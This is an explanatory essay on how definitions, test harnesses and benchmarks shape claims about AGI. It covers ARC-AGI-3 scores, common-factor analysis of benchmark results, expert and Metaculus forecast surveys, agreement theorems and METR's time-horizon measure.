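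OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI had already found this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8 percent on a set of puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect itself.

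A harness can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents, a company that makes software for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the company's harness and 30.16 percent without it. Astra scores about twice as high as Opus 5 when neither has a harness, but the two are indistinguishable when both have one.

Companies have some room to choose the number they publicize. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The fair comparison, with both on the standard harness, was 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent. That is still an enormous improvement, but it doesn't suggest that Astra has finished the test.

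Astra's 62.7 percent may not be below the human level, either. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the median for people who completed it, excluding those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. Astra was scored on a different set of games, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that the benchmark, like several definitions of AGI, requires more consistency than a typical person has.

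### A model or a system

Whether Astra has beaten ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether "Astra" means the trained model or the model plus the software that manages its memory. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also says a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

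Definitions of AGI also differ on whether to judge the model alone or the whole system built around it. OpenAI's charter refers to “systems”, which suggests that anything OpenAI ships with the model should count. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system. But Hendrycks and colleagues object to workarounds for abilities the model lacks.

A strict rule against outside help would be hard to apply fairly. A model retains nothing between requests unless software gives it a record of what happened, so every harness involves choices about memory. The standard harness is simple but not neutral, because Astra loses its plan after each action and has to rely on a few notes.

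A more useful question is who solved the problem. If engineers write a maze solver and connect it to a model, the engineers deserve much of the credit, and Chollet's formula would count the solver as knowledge the system already had. If the model writes the solver itself, it should get the credit. ARC Prize saw Astra do this in a third harness, where it could run code. In one game it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added others to fight guards and predict their patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and tools together.

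By this test, the adapter seems a legitimate part of the system, because OpenAI uses the same two features in its ordinary products and neither contains anything about the games. A harness that developers had tuned on ARC's games until the score rose would not seem legitimate, even if it used the same model.

### Better on one test and worse on another

Whether Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also depends on the test. In the standard harness, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times Sol's. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test based on economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point gap means that Astra would lose about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons with Sol.

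ARC-AGI-3 comes from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, while GDPval-AA is close to the charter's idea of economically valuable work. OpenAI would appear to have taken a large step toward AGI if judged by ARC-AGI-3, but a small step back if judged by GDPval-AA.

However, Astra did better than Sol on several other work-related tests. It scored 69 percent to Sol's 60 on a test of business workflows, and 59 percent to Sol's 40 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. It also scored about 90 Elo points higher on projects that would take people weeks. But it scored 68 percent to Sol's 72 on DeepSWE, a coding test, and TNW reports that it did worse at banking support. On GDPval-AA it took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have put less work into each task without being any less capable.

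Two versions of the same company's index can rank the same models differently. TNW reports that when Astra came out, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with Sol, the model it replaced, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private questions. On that version, Astra scored 53, six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the revision, but within about a week the revision had changed whether Astra counted as more intelligent than Sol.

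### One factor behind many benchmarks

A few conflicting results don't show that tests disagree in general. To check whether they do, researchers can make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the single number per model that best accounts for the variation in scores. Factor analysis and the related principal component analysis are based on this idea. If one number per model accounts for nearly all the variation, the benchmarks rank the models almost identically.

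A single number accounts for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks and found that the first component explained 79 percent of the variance. The figure was 75 percent for 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and almost 70 percent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), though the latter kept three factors. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks, and notes that the first component typically explains only 40 to 60 percent in tests of people.

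Zhu's data also allow a comparison between tests of paid or practical work and tests of academic and other skills. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu predicted a model's score on one of them from its results on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those results explained 77 percent of the variation, and a description with three factors explained 81 percent, a small advantage that disappeared with some prediction methods. Across many models, the two kinds of test mostly agree, which is good evidence for the technical view.

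Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine 39 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses models' scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and then how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test, but the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score marks AGI.

### How shared progress can look like one ability

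A strong common factor doesn't prove that a single ability causes the scores. Consider four invented models:

| Model | Year | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, coding and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.95, and one component explains 97 percent of the variance. But within each year, the model that scores higher on coding scores lower on mathematics. The component mostly measures how recently each model came out.

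Researchers can correct for this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar correction but measured the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common. That share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the sample was too small to rule out no real drop. A strong common factor remained in both studies, so even among models released at the same time, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on many others.

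That leftover factor could still have several causes. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on much of the same internet text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Models from companies with more computing power may also improve at many unrelated tasks at once. He cites Godfrey Thomson's 1916 argument about human intelligence. If a mind has 100 independent skills and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though no general ability exists.

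Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores look about the same. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all the tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

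The difference between the deep world and the contingent world matters for the claim that AGI is a single property. In the deep world, a company could train a system on some tasks and expect it to become good at the rest, while in the contingent world it would have to keep working to improve the system on each task.

Epoch AI found a small hint that a model's strengths depend partly on its developer's choices. The first component explained only about half the variance in its large and varied dataset. The second, which was only borderline significant, gave high scores to models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic chose to concentrate on coding agents, and that the benefits did not fully carry over to mathematics. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's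 *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point in two recent Claude models.

Krakauer reports a more dramatic sign of specialization, but there isn't yet good evidence that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among those from late 2024 onward, when companies began to release models that reason at length. The later group had only four models, and when he added models one at a time and kept the older ones, the figure stayed above 90 percent.

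### What a common factor cannot measure

Factor analysis depends on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that they all lack. If every model scores zero for long-term memory storage, that test has no variance and drops out of the analysis. The remaining benchmarks could agree perfectly while every model failed the same part of Hendrycks's definition.

People don't fit well on a scale based on AI models. Most people can solve ARC's puzzles but would do badly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single number can't describe both people and models, which is a serious problem for measuring AGI because nearly every definition compares machines with people.

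The evidence of late 2026 therefore supports part of the technical view. Several research groups, using different models and tests, have found that language models differ along one broad dimension of capability. The narrative view can't easily explain that, though it helps explain which of several honest scores a company announces. But the dimension has no natural threshold, and its cause is uncertain. Existing definitions of AGI set thresholds on quantities that have mostly risen together but are at very different distances from the human level.

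Epoch AI suggests testing for a deeper general ability by giving models an unusual task they could not have prepared for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, came close to this. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The games therefore looked unrelated to what other benchmarks measured, until OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness. Astra's general ability might have improved enough to handle the games, or OpenAI might have trained it on similar ones. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

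## How much AGI forecasts differ because of definitions

The date someone forecasts for AGI depends on what they count as AGI and how fast they expect progress to be, but the date alone doesn't show how much each contributes. To separate the two, researchers need forecasts from people who answered precisely worded questions, preferably several about similar events.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

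The largest set of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), along with those of a similar survey of 738 researchers in 2022.

The questions about human-level AI did not use the term AGI. One group of respondents forecast *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached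 a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, called the two questions "logically similar". Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, and the definitions don't explain why respondents expected it decades later.

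Grace and her colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation group first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about these specific jobs may have made respondents more cautious in their later forecasts. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have thought about physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions.

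In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor requires "economic deployment", but the wording of the AI Impacts survey question rules out that requirement. AI Impacts could test the effect of the job questions by also asking them of the HLMI group.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. It asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years among respondents who gave years, and within 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

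*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw survey answers. Respondents asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30 percent. Both groups had the same definition, so asking for a probability instead of a year was enough to move the forecast by many years.

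Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and full automation answers, partly because he found that people quoted the HLMI result far more often. His combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Combining the answers makes it harder to quote only the earlier date, but it also averages two contradictory sets of answers. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that it is an improvement.

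His figures for a single question are better evidence of real disagreement, because the respondents had all read the same definition in the same form. When they were asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70 percent gave answers from 4 to 75 percent. Researchers did not seem to realize how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10 percent said "a lot".

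All these dates show what researchers believed in 2023, and some of the forecasts now look much too late. Respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved one long-standing problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, though it is not a Millennium Prize problem. A new survey might produce earlier dates even if the definition of HLMI stayed the same, as it did between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast moved 13 years earlier.

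### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, has to specify how it will settle each question. These *resolution criteria* define AGI as a single system that passes every test on a list.

The tests for "weakly general AI" include a Turing test and scoring at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system must read the exam from images and have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. The tests for "general AI" include a Turing test, tests of knowledge and programming, and robotic tasks such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, a system could pass all the "general AI" tests and still be unable to act independently enough to replace human workers.

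In the second half of 2026, the forecasts stood as follows:

| Question | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The choice between these definitions moves the median forecast by about three years. But the middle half of the forecast for general AI alone spans eight and a half years, so agreeing on that definition would leave more uncertainty than it removed. That range reflects both disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty.

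Both dates have moved earlier. As recently as June 2026, the median for weakly general AI was June 2028, almost ten months later than it is now. For general AI, Sarma and colleagues report that the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Forecasters expect to wait until 2027 for a system that passes a mathematics exam for teenagers, even though AI is already proving research theorems. The limit on SAT exams in the training data may be part of the reason. Companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes many old SAT exams, so a system could be brilliant at mathematics and still not qualify. The condition made sense as a way to rule out memorization, but it makes the forecast date depend partly on whether anyone chooses to build a system that meets it.

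Another Metaculus question asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. The median answer is 28 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different groups, and far fewer people answered this question. Still, the order would be very strange if "general AI" simply meant human-level intelligence, but less so if forecasters have the specific tests in mind and expect the robotics to take longest.

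### What the expert panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026.

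Wave 8 used a much more exact definition of AGI than OpenAI's charter. To qualify, a commercially available system must do two things:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The professionals' performance in 2025 is the standard, so the target doesn't move as people start using better tools.

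Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. They did not directly forecast when it would exist. The median expert said 80 percent. If the panel did reach agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

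The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree this century, so it is earlier than the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. An overall chance of 50 percent corresponds to 62.5 percent of the cases in which the panel does agree, which falls about halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, or around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

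The panel's definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, lets a system fail at one task in ten, and allows it to cost more than a person. Yet the panel's date is later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The difference therefore probably comes from who answered and how the institute asked, especially since progress since 2023 should have brought the date closer.

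One likely influence is the requirement that the panel agree. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticized an earlier question that asked what share of panelists would describe AI progress as "rapid". The institute had reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. To show why predicting a panel's verdict is different from predicting progress, titotal imagined someone who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. She expects the panel to recognize it 90 percent of the time, but also to announce it wrongly 20 percent of the time. Her probability that the panel will announce rapid progress is then

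$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

The institute corrected its report. It had a good reason to ask about the panel, because it could not score the forecasts without an agreed judge. But the Wave 8 question also mixes when AGI will arrive with when experts will agree that it has. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045.

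Even so, the definition probably explains much of the difference between the panel and Metaculus. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, while Metaculus users gave 2030 for general AI. Many people in both groups have practice at forecasting, but the panel's definition requires a system to beat excellent professionals in every office job, while Metaculus's requires it to pass a few tests. Sarma and colleagues say that sites like Metaculus need narrow targets they can verify, which tends to make their forecast dates earlier. They also warn that the sites' users may not be representative, so definitions may not explain the whole 17-year difference.

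The panelists also disagree when the definition leaves little room for interpretation. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent.

In Wave 8, the institute also asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The median superforecaster expected a system to succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037. The groups differed by up to nine years even though answering the question doesn't require defining intelligence.

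When the survey opened in April, the longest time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the record had risen most of the way to the forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

### Restating two forecasts for one event

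Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI. They write that people with similar training in the same organization, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They don't measure how much of the disagreement has other causes, but the survey results support their conclusion.

They think forecasters often confuse three stages. *Capability* begins when a system with certain abilities first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when people use those abilities in ordinary products and work. *Societal transformation* starts when the effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect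 on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

In a hypothetical example, Ruth expects AGI in 2031 and Omar expects it in 2051. Ruth uses "AGI" to mean that some laboratory has a system that can do nearly all desk work as well as a professional. Omar uses it to mean that machines actually do most of the paid work in the economy. A colleague asks each of them to forecast both events.

| Event | Ruth | Omar | Gap |
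|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory has a system that can do nearly all desk work | 2031 | 2039 | 8 years |
| Machines do most paid work | 2038 | 2051 | 13 years |

If Ruth and Omar both forecast the laboratory system, 8 years of the original 20-year gap remain, so their definitions accounted for 12 years, or 60 percent. If they both forecast the change in paid work, 13 years remain, so their definitions accounted for 7 years, or 35 percent. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ because Ruth expects machines to take over most paid work 7 years after the laboratory system exists, and Omar expects that to take 12. They disagree by 8 years about when the laboratory system will exist and by another 5 about how quickly the economy will change after that. No single percentage can therefore describe how much of their disagreement comes from definitions, and the same is true of the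 experts' disagreement.

Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. If Ruth had defined AGI by paid work and Omar had defined it by the laboratory system, they would have forecast 2038 and 2039. Their forecasts would have seemed only a year apart, even though they disagreed by 8 years on one event and 13 on the other.

The colleague could do this calculation only because both of them forecast both events. AI Impacts put its two questions to different people, so nobody can do the same calculation for any individual respondent to its survey.

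### What forecasters still disagree about

The remaining disagreement depends on questions that Sarma and colleagues call *cruxes*. The *capability crux* is whether current methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether a new approach is needed. Supporters of current methods point out that performance has improved predictably as training runs have grown by several orders of magnitude. Skeptics point to failures on unfamiliar problems and argue that the systems lack a proper model of the world. Supporters tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s, while the strongest skeptics say the 2050s or later.

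Sarma's group suggests watching whether the largest new models do well on tasks truly unlike their training. Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture is some evidence that they can, at least in mathematics, where others can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about work such as running a company, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

Ruth and Omar's other 5 years come from the *diffusion crux*, which is how fast AI will change the economy once it is capable enough. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is weak evidence about today's systems, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates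 of how much AI helps them.

The speed of adoption affects an AGI forecast only if the definition depends on what happens in the economy. Someone who expects slow adoption can accept Ruth's date for the laboratory system and still expect the transformation of work in the 2040s or later.

The *takeoff crux* is how quickly AI will improve after it reaches the human level, especially if it can automate AI research. Even here, definitions differ. Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time between human-level and superintelligent AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls it slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few days but the economy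 took years to respond, Bostrom would call the takeoff fast and Christiano could call it slow.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks well-known forecasters who have published more than one dated forecast and who define AGI similarly, roughly as the automation of most cognitive labor. Their dates still differ. Only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Because they kept using similar definitions, a change in what they meant by AGI is unlikely to explain the shift. They were probably responding to new AI systems, to each other, or both.

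## Whether shared benchmarks could make forecasts converge

Forecasters who move their dates together may only be copying each other. They would have a better reason to converge if they accepted the same tests in advance and changed their forecasts in response to the results. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which rational people must end up agreeing, and a shared benchmark meets only some of those conditions.

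### What the theorems on agreement require

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same *prior*, the probability they give an event before seeing any evidence. Each then sees some evidence and reaches a new probability, a *posterior*. He proved that if their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal, even if the two saw quite different evidence. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

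A card version of one of Aumann's examples shows why knowing each other's estimates isn't enough for two people to agree. Somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann says 1/2 and Ben, who can rule out only the 4, says 1/3. They disagree even though each could have worked out the other's estimate beforehand.

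Now Ben announces his 1/3, and Ann repeats her 1/2. If Ann had known that the card was high, Ben's announcement would have told her it was the 3, and she would have dropped her estimate to zero. Because she stayed at 1/2, Ben concludes that the card is low and moves to 1/2 too. They now agree, though neither has shown the other any evidence.

This works because Ann and Ben start from the same prior and trust each other's reasoning. AGI forecasters often do neither. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other still "disagree heartily" about probabilities and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

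David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped the requirement of equal priors in 1962. They proved that two people who watch the same endless stream of data and update on it correctly will eventually make almost identical predictions about the rest of the stream, provided they meet a condition called absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”* that this means the two people have to agree on which events are possible. If one of them gives an event a probability of zero, no amount of data can persuade her that it will happen.

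For AGI, the stream of data could be benchmark results. But the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and it applies only to predictions about more data of the same kind. Two forecasters could come to agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether the systems that achieve them are close to AGI.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied this second kind of agreement in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* and proved that a tiny doubt about how the data relate to the truth can keep two people's beliefs far apart forever. In one of their examples, a university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. She becomes keener on a candidate for promotion if he has two more papers in it than she thought, but if he has 2,000 more, she starts to doubt what she heard about the journal. Similarly, a system that passes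 every test could convince one forecaster that it is generally intelligent and another that developers have learned how to train for tests.

Whether a small doubt does this depends on how quickly the probabilities people assign fall off as results get more surprising. Acemoglu and his coauthors also show that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge, so a year of agreement among forecasters doesn't prove that they will keep agreeing.

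### How a passed test can widen a disagreement

Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI soon, and B thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They use the same definition. A system then passes a benchmark that both of them consider well made. By Bayes' rule, each should now believe

$$P(\text{soon} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{soon}) \, P(\text{pass} \mid \text{soon})}{P(\text{soon}) \, P(\text{pass} \mid \text{soon}) + P(\text{not soon}) \, P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not soon})}$$

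A thinks a pass had a 0.9 probability if AGI is near and 0.1 if it isn't. B also says 0.9 if AGI is near, but 0.8 if it isn't, because B expects companies to train for the benchmark either way. After the pass, A's probability that AGI is near rises from 50 percent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent, while B's rises from 20 percent to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 percent.

| | A | B | Gap in points |
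|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| After a pass | 90% | 22% | 68 |
| After a failure | 10% | 11% | 1 |
| After a pass, if B accepted A's 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 69% | 21 |

A and B both accept the score but disagree about what a pass means, and neither has made a mistake. A failure would have brought their forecasts close together, because both expected a system to pass if AGI was near. But B, the AGI skeptic, was more confident that the system would pass, giving it an 82 percent chance compared with A's 50 percent.

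A and B could have worked this out before the test. Weighting each possible gap by its probability, A should expect a gap of about 35 points afterward, and B should expect 56. Both should therefore predict that this benchmark will widen the gap between them.

More tests of the same sort would eventually persuade B. Each pass on an independent test multiplies A's odds by 9 and B's by only 1.125, so A reaches almost 99 percent after two passes, while B needs twelve to exceed 50 percent. But real benchmarks are not independent, since the same training can raise scores on many of them.

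### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is probably the measure that AGI forecasters share most widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

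A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. GPT-5's fell from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes when METR required success 80 percent of the time. METR's curve has roughly the form

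$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $b$ is how steeply success declines. GPT-5's two figures imply that $b$ is about 0.8. At a success rate of 99 percent, the same curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate, so that last figure is only an extrapolation. But a programmer who checks everything an agent writes can use one that succeeds half the time, while a hospital that can't check might need 99 percent.

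Forecasters have drawn different conclusions from the two rates. After *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported GPT-5's figures on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called the 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The scenario's curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so the scenario was too fast, but only by months.

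METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first paper on this measure, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months.

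### From a time horizon to a date

A forecaster who uses a time horizon has to decide which length would count as success and how fast the horizon will grow. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and shows when it would reach two possible thresholds.

| Threshold | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work (170 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
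| A year of work (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

The AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* have run into both difficulties in trying to predict when there will be an *automated coder*. They define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they don't know which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether the doubling of time horizons will keep getting faster. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

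Even so, new measurements have moved forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be at most about 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is at about the top of her range. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

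The measure has also led people to forecast later dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility. When GPT-5 reached little more than two hours, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not made a large jump. A single number could change these forecasters' dates because they had agreed in advance that the time horizon mattered.

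*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The data on human times are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others.

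A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth may have required little improvement in ability.

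The biggest dispute is about how much the tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons he inferred from the chart were 33 times as long as those on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of hours, whereas METR's is about a week.

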